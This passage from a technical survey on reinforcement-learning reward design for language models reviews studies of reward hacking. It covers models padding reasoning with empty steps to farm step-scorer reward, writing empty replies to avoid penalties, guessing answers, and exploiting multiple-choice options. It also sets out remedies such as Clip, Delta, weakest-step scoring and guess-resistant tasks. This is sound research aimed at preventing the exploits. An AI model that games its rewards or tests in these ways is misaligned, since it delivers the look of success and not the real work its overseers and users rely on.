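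On HotpotQA, an AI judge marked 67.2% of the Proof-of-Use agent's answers correct, compared with 61.7% for the retrained DeepResearcher with the same tools. On 2WikiMultihopQA, another set of questions that require several documents, the figures were 78.0% and 67.4%. The Proof-of-Use agent first learned from example rollouts written by GPT-5. These don't explain its advantage, because a version trained only on them scored 45.5% on HotpotQA and 41.9% on 2WikiMultihopQA.

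The altered-evidence test measures whether the model's verdict on the passages changes, not whether its answer does, so a model could learn to recognize irrelevant passages while still answering from memory. The check on the final answer makes this harder, but a remembered answer may happen to agree with the cited text.

### Withdrawing step rewards during training

Step rewards are most useful early in training, when the agent rarely succeeds and the final result gives it little to learn from. Designers can use them at that stage and remove them before the agent starts pursuing them instead of completing the task.

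*Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) proposes a method for guidance that is hard to express as a potential. It biases the agent's choices toward a person's advice at first, then gradually reduces the bias to zero. An earlier method tried to learn a potential from any advice, such as "move right or down" in a grid, but the paper shows that its claimed guarantee was false and that bad advice could permanently mislead the agent. Correcting the formula restored the guarantee, but good advice then no longer sped up learning. With the new method, good advice sped up learning in the paper's experiments, and the agent recovered from bad advice.

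In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) tested a similar idea on agents that edit movie trailers. They trained Qwen3.5-9B for 50 updates on tasks such as choosing shots, ordering them and adding sound. One AI model scored each turn, and a separate system scored the final result, using a different AI model where a task required judgment. They compared three versions of the reward: the first used only the final result, the second added turn scores at a constant weight of 0.5, and the third reduced that weight to zero between updates 20 and 30.

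| Training | Overall score | Tool calls per rollout | Rollouts cut off by a limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.284 | 61.4 | 1.5% |
| Final result only | 0.413 | 52.2 | 0.3% |
| Turn scores at constant weight | 0.334 | 165.8 | 44.1% |
| Turn scores withdrawn | 0.447 | 99.5 | 6.2% |

With constant turn scores, the agent inspected more images and wrote longer reasoning, which the judge's scores encouraged, but it often ran out of budget before delivering anything. After update 30, the turn scores kept rising while the final results got worse, so monitoring only the turn scores would have hidden the decline.

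After the turn scores were withdrawn, the agent continued much of its inspection and regained most of its lost ability to finish. Almost all the improvement over training only on final results came from the longest task, adding sound and transitions to a rough edit, where the score rose from 0.201 to 0.293. On the other three tasks, it averaged 0.568, compared with 0.559 for the agent trained only on final results. An agent that can learn a short task from its final result gains little from turn scores. The agent whose scores were withdrawn still made almost twice as many tool calls as the one trained only on final results, so some of the habit remained after the scores were gone.

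The timing has to suit the task. Zhao and colleagues chose updates 20 to 30 after seeing when training with constant turn scores went wrong, so they needed a complete failed run first. Proof-of-Use adjusts the timing automatically. It starts by giving more weight to whether the evidence supports the answer, then shifts weight to whether the answer is correct as the agent's recent accuracy rises. When Ma and colleagues replaced this gradual shift with a fixed average of the two rewards, the agent learned more slowly and reached a lower final score.

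## Why do language models pad and repeat their reasoning, and what stops them?

A language model can collect a small reward repeatedly without using any tools. If a scorer rewards each step of a written solution, the model can earn more by writing more steps. The extra steps may restate an earlier line, announce what comes next or consist of a single word. Rewarding long answers can have the same effect.

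### Telling rewarded repetition from ordinary loops

Language models also repeat themselves when no reward encourages it. They learn to write by predicting existing text, in which a phrase that has just appeared is more likely than usual to appear again. Once a model has repeated a line, it becomes more likely to repeat it again, and the loop may continue until the response reaches its length limit. Counting repeated phrases therefore can't show whether the reward caused the repetition.

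The most direct way to test whether a scorer rewards repetition is to add some to a finished solution by hand and score it again. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) took a solution to a problem about sharing baseball cards and inserted copies of a middle step, or added meaningless steps such as "Step done." at the end. The total reward rose sharply. Since no policy had generated the added steps, the increase could only have come from the scorer.

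Training curves can also help show whether a reward is encouraging repetition. *Linking Process to Outcome* (Zhang, Shan and colleagues, 2025) plots reward, response length, repetition and accuracy together. With two existing methods of scoring steps, reward and repetition rose while accuracy fell. By contrast, an ordinary loop should lower the reward, because it often ends without an answer. A second run from the same starting model, without the suspected reward, makes the comparison stronger.

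It also matters whether the verifier accepts the repetitive responses. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B with a mixture of scores for reasoning steps and final-answer checks. Until training step 360, wrong responses were longer and more repetitive than right ones, and training remained stable. At step 361, highly repetitive responses began to appear among those the verifier accepted, and training had collapsed by step 365.

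In this case, the answer check gave no extra reward for repetition, but it gave full reward to correct responses that happened to contain it. Loops had been harmless while they occurred only in failed responses, but they could spread once they appeared in correct ones. Cheng and colleagues tried giving no reward to correct responses with a high repetition score. This helped little, because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the score didn't detect.

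### A step scorer that pays for empty steps

Gao and colleagues first found that step scores can cause padding. They trained Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small language model, on mathematics problems. A correct final answer earned a reward of 5. A process reward model, a neural network that scores each step of a solution, could add as much as 1 more per step.

The model began to write many short steps that contributed nothing. In one example, where it had to find the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern", which scored 0.98, and "Establish formula", which scored 0.96, without doing what they described. Later steps shrank to single words and an emoji. These scored only 0.12 to 0.20, but every positive score added to the return, which reached about 146, more than a correct answer could earn.

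The way the researchers labeled the scorer's training data probably contributed. They had another model continue each partial solution eight times, and labeled the latest step correct if any of the eight continuations reached the right answer. An empty step leaves the earlier reasoning intact, so continuations can succeed about as often as before, and the step can be labeled correct even though it adds nothing.

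Gao and colleagues also tried an outcome reward model, which predicts whether the whole solution is right. It made almost no difference, presumably because the training already included a direct check of the answer. The table shows accuracy on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems.

| Reward used in training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (before training) | 24.9% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% |
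| Final answer and outcome score | 30.6% |
| Final answer and step scores | 11.2% |
| Final answer and step scores with Clip | 30.3% |
| Final answer and step scores with Delta | 30.7% |
| Final answer and step scores with both | 31.4% |

The 11.2% accuracy was measured after one pass through the training questions, because performance deteriorated badly in later passes. The other trained models had five passes. Rescaling the step scores to a standard range only delayed the decline, with accuracy at 29.7% after two passes and 12.4% after five.

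### Clip and Delta

The last three rows use two remedies that Gao and colleagues devised. Write s_k for the score of step k, and K for the number of steps. Clip replaces each score with

r_k = min(s_k − η, 0),

where η is a threshold that the designer chooses so that most steps meet it. A step at or above the threshold earns nothing, and a step below it loses reward. Extra steps can therefore never add to the total.

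Delta replaces each score with the difference between it and the next one:

r_k = s_k − s_{k+1} for k < K − 1, r_{K−1} = s_{K−1}, and r_K = 0.

The last step gets no step reward because the check on the final answer already covers it. Adding up the rewards cancels the intermediate scores and leaves only s₁.

Suppose a solution has four steps, A to D, that score 0.9, 0.6, 0.8 and 0.7, and the model writes step C four times instead of once. The Clip threshold is 0.7.

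| Step | Score | Clip | Delta |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.6 | −0.1 | −0.2 |
| C | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C again | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C again | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| C again | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 |
| D | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 5.4 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| Total without the copies | 3.0 | −0.1 | 0.9 |

The copies add 2.4 to the plain sum and nothing to either of the other totals.

Two simpler remedies fail on the same example. Dividing the total by the number of steps gives 0.75 for the original solution and 0.77 for the padded one, because step C scores above the average. Subtracting 0.5 for every step gives 1.0 and 1.9, because each copy still adds more than 0.5. Gao and colleagues found that both length normalization and a length penalty could favor padded solutions in tests with added repetition.

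Delta removes only part of the incentive to pad. Training credits each step with the sum of the rewards from that step onward. Under Delta, this sum equals the step's own score plus the reward for the final answer. An empty step that scores 0.98 still gets more credit than a useful one that scores 0.8, although it no longer raises the credit of every step before it. With a threshold of 0.8 or lower, Clip gives both steps the same reward, which may be why combining Clip with Delta gave the highest accuracy.

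Clip and Delta made the step scores safe to use, but the scores added little benefit over rewarding only the final answer. Gao and colleagues trained six models with both remedies and compared their accuracy on MATH with that from answer-only training. When the models always chose the most probable next token, the difference was between −0.4 and +0.9 percentage points. When the models sampled their responses at random, the gain was 0.4 to 1.8 points.

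### A reward for length that leads to padding

A model can also pad its reasoning when no one scores the steps. In *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, Yeo, Tong and colleagues (2025) took models that had learned to write long solutions from a stronger model's examples and trained them with a reward only for correct answers. The responses kept growing until many exceeded the limit of about 16,000 tokens, and accuracy fell.

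To control this, the researchers made the reward depend on length. Shorter correct answers earned more than longer ones. Wrong answers were penalized less if they were longer, to encourage the model to think longer about problems it couldn't yet solve. For example, if a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens earned −0.9 and one of 10,000 tokens earned −0.5, the model could gain 0.4 by adding 9,000 tokens of any kind.

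The new reward stabilized training at first and raised accuracy. But with enough training, the model began to lengthen its responses to hard questions by repeating itself. It also used the word "alternatively" less often, which suggests it was trying fewer approaches even as it wrote more. The problem was worse when accuracy was low, because wrong responses benefited from extra length.

Yeo and colleagues penalized repeated n-grams, which are runs of n consecutive tokens. The penalty worked best when they applied it to the repeated tokens themselves, which directly identifies what the model should avoid. A single penalty on the whole response also counts against the sound reasoning before the repetition, and the model needs many examples to learn which part caused the penalty.

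The discount factor sets how much of a reward or penalty reaches earlier tokens. With a factor of 0.99, a token ten places before a repetition gets about 90% of the penalty, and one 500 places before it gets less than 1%. This is useful for discouraging repetition but harmful for rewarding correctness, since an important idea may come thousands of tokens before the answer. When the researchers discounted the correctness reward too heavily, the model abandoned approaches that didn't quickly lead to an answer, and its performance fell. They therefore used a low factor for the repetition penalty and a high one for the correctness reward.

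The model trained with a repetition penalty wrote shorter responses and did better on the benchmarks than one trained with the same length reward but no penalty. How strong the penalty needs to be depends on the task, since lower accuracy creates more pressure to pad.

### What a repetition penalty can cost

Good mathematical writing also contains repetition. Someone solving x² + 3x + 2 = 0 may copy the expression several times while factoring it and checking the roots. A penalty on repeated short runs of tokens applies to this copying as well as to padding.

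In *HAPO*, Huang, Zhang and Cardie (2025) trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to reason concisely. Their method, History-Aware Policy Optimization, records the shortest correct solution found so far for each problem and gives extra reward to correct solutions that are shorter. It reduced the average response from 7,710 tokens to 3,937, while average accuracy on three benchmarks fell from 64.1% to 62.2%.

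They then added a repetition penalty based on the one by Yeo and colleagues. It subtracted the share of a response's tokens that belonged to repeated three-token sequences. If 40% of the tokens belonged to such sequences, the response lost 0.4, compared with the 1 it could earn for a correct answer.

| Benchmark | HAPO | HAPO with repetition penalty |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 79.1% | 73.6% |
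| MATH-500 | 81.1% | 73.1% |
| AIME 2024 | 26.6% | 17.7% |
| Average length in tokens | 3,937 | 3,394 |

The penalty shortened responses by another 14% but lowered accuracy by 5 to 9 points on each benchmark. Huang and colleagues suspect it was too strong, and suggest longer runs and a lower weight. They also subtracted it from the reward for the whole response, the version Yeo and colleagues had found less effective. Their setup already favored short responses, so there may have been little padding left to remove.

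### Scoring a solution by its weakest step

Cheng and colleagues blame the practice of adding step scores together. A sum can grow with every extra step, but the lowest score in a solution can't. Their method, PURE, therefore judges a solution by its weakest step. If step w has the lowest score, the return from step t is

G_t = min(s_t, …, s_K) for t ≤ w, and 0 for t > w.

In the example with steps A to D, the solution is worth 0.6 whether step C appears once or four times. Steps after the weakest one get no credit or blame, because they can't change the minimum.

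When Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The model had learned to write steps that planned the solution, which scored well, and to skip the calculations, where it might make a mistake. By step 80, its average score on five mathematics benchmarks was about 30, down from 39.5 at the start.

With weakest-step scoring, the model averaged 49.3 without any feedback on whether its final answers were right. Training only on final answers gave 48.3 and took about three times as many training steps to reach the same accuracy on MATH-500. Both scores come from the best version saved during each run, so they don't reflect the later failure of the model trained only on step scores. At training step 270, that model's step reward rose while its accuracy dropped sharply.

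This time the model wrote too little. It produced responses such as "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. The step scorer uses only the current step and what came before it, not whether anything follows, so a polite phrase scored well because it contained no mistake. Weakest-step scoring had removed the reward for extra steps, but each real step could still lower the minimum score, so it was safest for the model to write no real steps.

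The same failure occurred in every run that used only step scores. Cheng and colleagues prevented it in their main experiment by also checking the final answer on a tenth of the training problems. This raised the average score to 53.3, 5 points above answer-only training, but 4.5 of those points come from one benchmark of 40 problems, where the model solved nine more. The evidence that checking some answers keeps training stable is stronger than the evidence for such a large gain in accuracy.

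### Tying step rewards to the outcome

Conditional Reward Modeling (CRM), the method that Zhang and colleagues propose, also makes it impossible to earn more by adding steps. Its scorer estimates h(t), the probability that a solution first goes wrong at step t, given that everything before it was sound. The reward for the step is

r_t = log(1 − h(t)).

This is never positive. A step with a 20% chance of being the first mistake lowers the total by 0.22, and one with a 2% chance lowers it by 0.02. Fifty harmless copies of an earlier line, each with a 2% chance, would together lower it by about 1.

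The rewards for a solution add up to the logarithm of

S(T) = (1 − h(1)) × (1 − h(2)) × … × (1 − h(T)),

which is the estimated probability that the whole solution of T steps is right. Each step is therefore worth exactly as much as it changes that estimate. PURE ignores all but the weakest step, while CRM counts every doubtful one.

Zhang and colleagues derive the reward from the shaping theorem of Ng and colleagues, using log S as the potential, but this potential isn't zero at the end of a solution, so the theorem's guarantee doesn't apply. Without a check on the final answer, the model learns to maximize only the scorer's estimate. A model could also avoid a penalty by leaving out a risky step, unless the scorer detects that the solution is incomplete.

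In the experiments, this didn't prevent the model from improving. The table gives the average accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B on six mathematics benchmarks after training.

| Training method | Step scores only | With checks on the final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary step scorer | 36.9% | – |
| PURE | 42.2% | 46.7% |
| CRM | 48.5% | 49.7% |
| Final answer only | – | 43.7% |

CRM's advantage is less certain than these averages suggest. Much of its lead over PURE comes from its 43.3% score on AIME 2024, which has only 30 problems. CRM got that score without answer checks, and scored 33.3% with them. Reliable extra information should not make a model worse, so the 10-point difference is probably noise.

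### Conditions under which lengthening cannot pay

*Cliff* (Han, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses another language model as a judge to find the first mistake in each wrong solution, instead of scoring every step. Training then treats the part before the mistake more leniently than the part after it. This is useful because a solution may be sound for several pages before it fails. But it also creates a new opportunity for padding, because a model that can't solve a problem could write more and more harmless text before its first mistake.

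Cliff starts from the two advantages that GRPO would assign, A_cor for correct solutions and A_inc for wrong ones. In a wrong solution, the tokens before the first mistake get λ × A_cor instead of A_inc, where λ is a number the designer sets. Cliff then subtracts the average, b, from every token's advantage.

Suppose half of 16 solutions are correct, all have 1,000 tokens, and each wrong one fails halfway through. Then A_cor is 1 and A_inc is −1.

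| Tokens | Advantage with λ = 0 | Advantage with λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| In a correct solution | +0.75 | +0.50 |
| Before the mistake in a wrong solution | −0.25 | +0.50 |
| From the mistake onward | −1.25 | −1.50 |

When λ = 1, each token of padding before a mistake earns as much reward as a token of a correct solution, but setting λ to 0 makes every extra token reduce the reward.

Han and colleagues derive two general conditions on λ from this. A wrong solution can't outrank a correct one in total if λ is less than the average length of correct solutions divided by the maximum length, a ratio of about 0.3 in their training. A wrong solution can't gain from a longer opening if λ is no more than b / A_cor, which is close to zero because b was typically about 0.05. Setting λ to 0 satisfies both conditions. The method must also treat any solution that reaches the length limit as wrong from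 its first token, because otherwise a model could avoid making a mistake by never finishing.

The analysis assumes that b is positive. If wrong solutions are much longer than correct ones and fail early, b can be negative, which gives the tokens before the mistake a positive advantage even when λ = 0. Han and colleagues set these cases aside because such a group pushes responses to be shorter overall.

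They tested three values of λ on a model with 4 billion parameters, using four sets of mathematics problems.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 61.7% | 1,279 |
| Cliff, λ = 0 | 65.7% | 1,506 |
| Cliff, λ = 0.5 | 64.7% | 1,481 |
| Cliff, λ = 1 | 64.0% | 1,959 |

Responses were about 30% longer with λ = 1 than with λ = 0, and slightly less accurate. Setting λ = 0.5 breaks both conditions but didn't lengthen the responses, so the conditions were stricter than necessary in a run of 200 training steps. Even with λ = 0, Cliff produced longer responses than GRPO. The conditions remove the reward for padding, but the model can still write more when that helps it get further before a mistake.

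The method also depends on how accurately the judge finds the first mistake. Han and colleagues instruct the judge to treat repetition and incoherent text as mistakes, so the lenient part of a solution ends where the judge recognizes padding, but padding that looks like reasoning could still pass. When the judges were given a correct solution, they placed the first mistake an average of 1.2 to 3.8 sentences away from where people placed it.

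### Repetition under rubric rewards

Stories and health advice have no final answer to check, so designers often use a rubric, a list of criteria that an AI judge applies to each response. A model can then earn reward through any habit the criteria favor, including adding a stock phrase or an extra paragraph.

In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B to write short fiction. With a fixed rubric, the training reward rose almost to its maximum, but the model's win rate against its untrained version did not consistently improve. The model also kept only 73% of its entropy, a measure of how unpredictable its word choices are.

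Their alternative compares stories in pairs and rewards each story for the share of comparisons it wins. It adds a new criterion every 100 training steps and gives the newest criterion half the weight, so a habit that satisfies the old criteria soon earns less. The model trained this way kept 93% of its entropy and won 73.9% of comparisons with the untrained version, while the model trained on a fixed rubric won 57.5%.

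Lower entropy is a warning sign of repetition but doesn't measure it. A model can choose words predictably without repeating itself within a story, or it can tell nearly the same story every time. Counting repeated phrases separately within and across stories would distinguish these cases, as long as the designer keeps the counts out of the reward.

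## How can the answer to a task be made hard to guess?

Even if a verifier checks only the final answer, a designer can choose tasks on which guesses almost always fail. A large number of possible answers is not enough, because a policy gets many tries during training and can often rule out most of the possibilities without solving the task.

### How repeated tries add up

Suppose each try has a chance p of being right and the tries are independent. All k tries fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so at least one succeeds with probability

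1 − (1 − p)^k.

Eight random guesses at a four-option question include the right answer 90% of the time. If each guess has a 1% chance of being right, that falls to 7.7%.

| Chance per try | 8 tries | 16 tries | 160 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 99.6% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 4 | 90.0% | 99.0% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 10 | 57.0% | 81.5% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 100 | 7.7% | 14.9% | 80.0% |
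| 1 in 1,000 | 0.8% | 1.6% | 14.8% |

With 16 rollouts per problem, a policy gets 160 tries at each answer over ten passes through the training set. Over that many tries, even a 1% chance of guessing correctly produces at least one lucky reward on 80% of the problems the policy can't solve.

An average value of p can be misleading, so it is better to estimate p separately for each question. If a model guesses right half the time on half of the questions and never on the rest, its average is 25%. With eight tries per question, it will find a right answer on about 50% of the questions, whereas it would find one on about 90% if p were 25% on every question.

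An acceptable p also depends on how often the policy solves the problem properly. Suppose it does so in 1% of rollouts and guesses in the rest. If 1% of the guesses are right, about half of its reward on that problem comes from guessing. To reduce that share to 10%, the designer would need a task where only about 0.1% of guesses are right.

### What a well-informed guesser would try

An AIME answer can be any whole number from 0 to 999, but a guesser's chance may be much better than 1 in 1,000. Suppose a problem asks how many real solutions an equation has. Someone who can't solve it might still estimate a 30% chance of one solution, 25% of two, 20% of none and 10% of three. If those estimates are sound, one guess has a 30% chance of being right, and four different guesses have an 85% chance of including the right answer. The chance of guessing correctly depends on how probable the most plausible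 answers are, not on how many answers the format allows. The small model that Mang and colleagues tested benefited from this when it produced many correct competition answers without any reasoning.

A large answer can also be easy to guess if small cases suggest a formula. For example, a task might be to find the 1,000th term of a sequence that begins 1, 3, 6, 10. A model that recognizes the pattern n(n + 1)/2 will answer 500,500 without proving that the pattern continues. Such guesses fail when the obvious pattern does not continue. For example, straight lines that connect every pair of points on a circle divide the inside of the circle into regions. If no three lines cross at the same point inside, one to five points give 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 regions. Doubling again would give 32 for six points, but the correct number is 31. If the task is to find the number of regions for 12 points, a model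 that guesses by doubling will answer 2,048 and be marked wrong, because the correct answer is 562.

*Seed1.5-Thinking* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the Chinese company ByteDance, introduces BeyondAIME, a benchmark that takes some of these precautions. Its 100 answers are whole numbers with no fixed upper limit, and none is a trivial value such as a number that appears in the problem. But ByteDance also rewrote some mathematics problems in its training data so that their answers would be whole numbers. Such answers are easier to check but may also be easier to guess, since Ren and colleagues found lower rates of guessing on problems that ask for a formula.

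### FrontierMath's 1% rule

The 2024 paper that introduced FrontierMath gives problem writers the rule of thumb that someone who hasn't done most of the mathematics should have less than about a 1% chance of guessing the answer.

Writers can make an answer hard to guess by asking for a very large number or a structured object, such as a matrix, where every part has to be right. If a matrix has nine entries and a guesser has a 50% chance of getting each one right independently, the chance of getting them all right is about 0.2%. In Epoch AI's FrontierMath benchmark, a model submits its answer as a short Python function, which can return such objects as well as ordinary numbers. The mathematician Bartosz Naskręcki, who wrote a problem for the benchmark's harder Tier 4 set, told Research in Poland (2025) that its answer had to be enormous to keep a model from finding it by luck.

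In the blog post *FrontierMath* (vEnhance, 2024), Evan Chen, who helps grade the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), compares FrontierMath with olympiad problems. Many olympiad problems have no answer to check, and the answers to the rest are often easy to guess but hard to prove. This is acceptable at the IMO because people grade the proofs. FrontierMath can't rely on graders, but its writers can assume that the solver has a computer, so they can ask for the result of a long calculation that is feasible only after the solver has found the right method. Chen describes this as replacing "write a proof" with "implement an algorithm in code", and recalls that the organizers ruthlessly rejected problems whose answers someone might guess by extending a pattern.

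### Informed guesses still work on some problems

These precautions didn't stop all guessing. Epoch AI asked 14 mathematicians to study 29 records of reasoning by o3-mini-high, an OpenAI model from early 2025, on FrontierMath problems. The model reached the right answer in 13 of them. In most of the 13, it didn't skip any of the intended reasoning, but in a substantial minority it guessed at least part of the way. In one case, it formed a correct conjecture through informal reasoning and used it to calculate the answer without trying to prove it.

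A large answer doesn't prevent a model from guessing an intermediate step. The 1% rule concerns people who haven't done most of the work, but a model can do much of the work and then guess the one difficult step. If the guess is right, the model can get the rest of the answer by ordinary calculation, however many digits it has. A designer therefore also has to look for intermediate steps that are much easier to guess than to prove.

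Problem writers also applied the rule unevenly. In a comment on the blog post *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, one contributor says they treated resistance to guessing as a critical requirement, but that another contributor, Daniel Litt, had not fully internalized it. The commenter concludes that the problems "vary greatly in guessability". A benchmark score could therefore include credit for some problems that were much easier to guess than the rule intended.

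### Checking an object instead of an answer

Epoch AI's newer collection, FrontierMath: Open Problems, has no answer key because no one has solved the problems. Solving most of them requires finding a mathematical object with certain properties, and a program checks whether the submitted object has them. A simple program might substitute whole numbers into an equation to see whether they satisfy it. According to Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath*, the problems are chosen so that checking an object is feasible but finding one by brute-force search is not.

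Some verifiers accept strong evidence instead of a proof. For example, mathematicians believe that no one can factor certain very large numbers within a given time without a general breakthrough. A program can check that a system has factored several of them within that time, although this doesn't prove that its method always works.

Epoch AI tries to set the requirements so that a system can pass only by doing something mathematically interesting. If the numbers in the factoring task were too small, a system could pass with an existing method. The staff test each verifier on related problems with known solutions, and people and AI models review its code. The staff still expect to adjust some verifiers after release. When a verifier accepts a solution, a mathematician must confirm it before Epoch AI adds it to the main chart of results.

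### Discard, convert or keep multiple-choice questions?

Few training tasks receive this much individual attention. Developers often have large collections of multiple-choice questions, which are simple to score but easy to guess. Some developers leave them out. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes excluding multiple-choice, true/false and proof questions from reinforcement learning because they could easily reward incorrect reasoning.

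ByteDance instead converted its multiple-choice questions into short-answer or fill-in-the-blank questions. This makes scoring harder, because the verifier has to recognize, for example, that 2¹⁹ and 524,288 are the same answer. *Seed1.5-Thinking* compares two AI verifiers on 456 difficult cases, chosen because the simpler verifier gave unstable results on them. The simpler verifier was right 82.7% of the time, while the other, which reasoned before deciding, was right 99.3% of the time but used much more computing power.

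At NVIDIA, Akter, Prabhumoye and colleagues (2025) combined the two approaches in *Nemotron-CrossThink*. They removed the options from questions that made sense without them and discarded the rest, such as "Which of the following ways we can file taxes?" To keep scoring simple, they also dropped open questions with answers longer than ten words. Training on only open questions gave results 1.21% better than training on a mixture of open and multiple-choice questions.

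Their other results suggest that the multiple-choice format isn't the only problem. When they trained Qwen2.5-7B only on multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, its average score on seven benchmarks fell from 44.8% to 34.8%. Training it on a different multiple-choice set, which they generated with AI models, raised the average slightly, from 44.8% to 45.7%.

### More options or more tempting ones?

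Guo, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Multiple-Choice Questions for RLVR*, argue for keeping the options. A good distractor attracts a model that has misunderstood the subject, so the model fails and training discourages the mistake. Removing the options also removes this signal. Their formula for the probability of unearned reward is

P(unearned) = P(flawed reasoning) × [(1 − λ)s + λ/n],

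where n is the number of options and λ is the weight of random guessing. The remaining weight, 1 − λ, goes to cases where the model has a preference despite its flawed reasoning, and s is the probability that this preference leads it to the correct option. A weak distractor makes s high because the model can easily eliminate it.

Suppose 60% of attempts have flawed reasoning, λ is 0.5 and s is 0.6. With four options, 25.5% of all attempts earn reward despite flawed reasoning. Increasing the number of options to ten lowers that share only to 21%, because the model can still eliminate most of them. Keeping four options but making the wrong ones tempting enough to reduce s to 0.2 would lower the share to 13.5%.

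To test the effect of the number of options, Guo and colleagues took about 8,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with ten options, and removed wrong options at random. They trained two small models on each version of the question set.

| Options in training | Llama-3.1-8B, 2-option test | Llama-3.1-8B, 10-option test | Qwen2-7B, 2-option test | Qwen2-7B, 10-option test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
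| 2 | 80.3% | 52.4% | 77.6% | 46.7% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 56.2% | 72.2% | 48.6% |
| 6 | 79.6% | 57.9% | 71.2% | 49.7% |
| 8 | 76.8% | 58.2% | 67.7% | 48.4% |
| 10 | 77.0% | 58.6% | 68.7% | 50.1% |

Each model did best when the test had the same number of options as its training questions, because it had partly adapted to that format. After training on two-option questions, both models chose A and B too often on ten-option questions, even though the researchers had spread the correct answers evenly over the ten letters. Training on a mixture of option counts avoided most of the drop in performance, so it is a sensible choice when the designer doesn't know how many options the model will face later.

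A second experiment reduced each question to the correct answer and one distractor. The researchers measured a distractor's strength by sampling eight answers from the model and calculating the distractor's share of the wrong ones. The table shows accuracy on the ten-option test after training with different distractors.

| Distractor kept | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 49.4% | 39.9% |
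| Random | 52.4% | 46.7% |
| Strongest | 53.2% | 47.0% |

Weak distractors were clearly harmful. The models soon answered many of the questions correctly in every attempt, which gives GRPO no training signal, and they wrote shorter responses. But the strongest distractors were less than one point better than random ones. These results support removing obviously wrong options more than searching for the most tempting ones.

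### How much better distractors help

Guo and colleagues nevertheless built a system, Iterative Distractor Curation, to find them. An AI model writes new wrong options, and the system keeps those that mislead the model it is about to train. Once it has enough, it replaces the weakest with any stronger one it finds, for up to seven rounds. They applied the system to medical exam questions and measured average accuracy on five medical benchmarks.

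| Training questions | Qwen2-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 39.39% | 48.63% |
| Original multiple choice | 40.89% | 49.45% |
| Best conversion to short answers | 40.89% | 50.91% |
| Curated distractors | 42.62% | 51.90% |

The gains of 3.2 and 3.3 points that the paper emphasizes are over the untrained models. The new distractors added 1.7 and 2.5 points over training on the original questions, and 1.7 and 1.0 points over the best of three ways of converting the questions.

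Even that comparison favors multiple choice, because four of the five benchmarks are multiple-choice tests and the option-count experiment showed that models do better in the format they trained on. On the fifth, PubMedQA, all three conversions beat the curated questions with Llama, though not with Qwen. PubMedQA isn't a good test of open answers either, since its answers are yes, no or maybe.

The repeated runs don't confirm the smaller gains over ordinary training. In those runs, models trained on the original questions averaged 39.3% and 48.6%, almost exactly what the untrained models scored in the main results. The worked example of the method starts with a question about a heart murmur that the model always answered correctly, and ends with three "new" distractors that are identical to the original ones. Either the example contains an error, or eight sampled answers are too few to measure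 a distractor's strength reliably.

There is better evidence that the design of the options affects unearned reward. An AI judge flagged correct answers reached through flawed reasoning, and people checked its verdicts. Increasing the number of options from two to ten reduced the rate of such answers from 24.1% to 9.5% across 400 pairs of responses. Using curated wrong options reduced it from 26.0% to 11.0% across 200 pairs.

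New distractors can also be correct. In 222 of 5,000 questions, the generator proposed at least one option that meant the same as the right answer, such as "thiamine" when the answer was vitamin B1. A separate language model check caught these, but the policy would be penalized for choosing any correct option that the check missed.

### Options that give the answer away

A model may be able to pick the right option without reading the question. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B to choose between the options with the question removed, then tested it on questions it hadn't seen.

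| Benchmark | Accuracy from options alone | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 39% | 25% |
| MMLU-Pro | 41% | 10% |
| SuperGPQA | 34% | 10% |
| TruthfulQA v2 | 83% | 50% |

Accuracy from the options alone was slightly higher on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, even though MMLU-Pro's ten options should have made guessing much harder. A language model wrote many of the extra distractors, and their style or content apparently helped distinguish them from correct answers. Iterative Distractor Curation has the same risk, since a model writes its distractors too. A policy trained on such questions for long enough might learn to recognize the distractors.

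These figures show what a model can learn to do, but not every model does it. Without the special training, Qwen3-4B got 23% on MMLU-Pro from the options alone, and a model that can see the question may ignore clues in the options.

*Reasoning Models are Test Exploiters* (Raman, Lundy and Leyton-Brown, 2025) tested 27 models on 15 benchmarks, showing them each question with and without its answer options. Models with more than about 50 billion parameters scored 30 to 40 points higher with the options, which is more than random guessing could explain. When a reasoning model was wrong without the options but right with them, it had simply picked the option closest to its own answer in only about 23% of cases. Models can also substitute each option into the problem or eliminate those that can't be right.

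The harder distractors in MMLU-Pro didn't reliably stop models from exploiting the answer options. Reasoning models exploited them more successfully than other models exploited the easier ones in MMLU. A later summary of *Reasoning Models Are Test Exploiters* adds that the wrong option a model chooses is often a misleading sign of its actual mistake. This weakens the argument that a model can learn from distractors which misunderstanding to correct.

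If a task has to be multiple-choice, Raman and colleagues suggest having the model reason before it sees the options. When models did this and then had to choose as soon as they saw the options, their multiple-choice scores remained a good guide to their performance on open questions. A designer can also replace the correct answer with "No other option is correct" in some questions, so that eliminating implausible options doesn't always lead to the right one. Most models did somewhat worse after this change.

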